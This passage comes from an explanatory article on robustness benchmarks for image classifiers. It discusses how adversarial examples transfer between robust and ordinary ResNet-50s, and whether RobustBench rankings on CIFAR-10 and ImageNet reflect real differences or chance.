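The advantage was much smaller at 4/255. Examples made on a robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 5.6% of the time, while those made on the ordinary network fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time. According to the study, changes of 16/255 can reduce accuracy simply by degrading the picture. Croce and colleagues had found the opposite in their collection, mostly on CIFAR-10. Examples transferred poorly from robust to ordinary networks but well from ordinary to robust ones. The two studies used different data and models, so it is unclear how general either result is.

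### Selection among published results

None of these comparisons measures the selection gap directly. They use published models, so they do not include the versions designers tried and discarded. RobustBench also tests one set of trained weights per entry and does not retrain the network with new random seeds.

There is some evidence about one part of the problem, the repeated use of the same test pictures. Croce and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 models on other collections, including CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of pictures meant to match the original. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 generally had higher robust accuracy on the other collections too, so the ranking is not just the result of a chance fit to one test set.

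Chance matters most when comparing neighbouring entries. On ImageNet, the top two entries score 59.68% and 59.56%. If both scores come from the 5,000 pictures in RobustBench's example command, the difference is six pictures. On CIFAR-10, the top entry leads by 0.61 points. If retraining changed each network's score with a standard deviation of half a point, the difference between two equally good networks would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, which is more than that lead. The top entry's 24-point lead over the adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2019 is far too large to be explained by this kind of chance.
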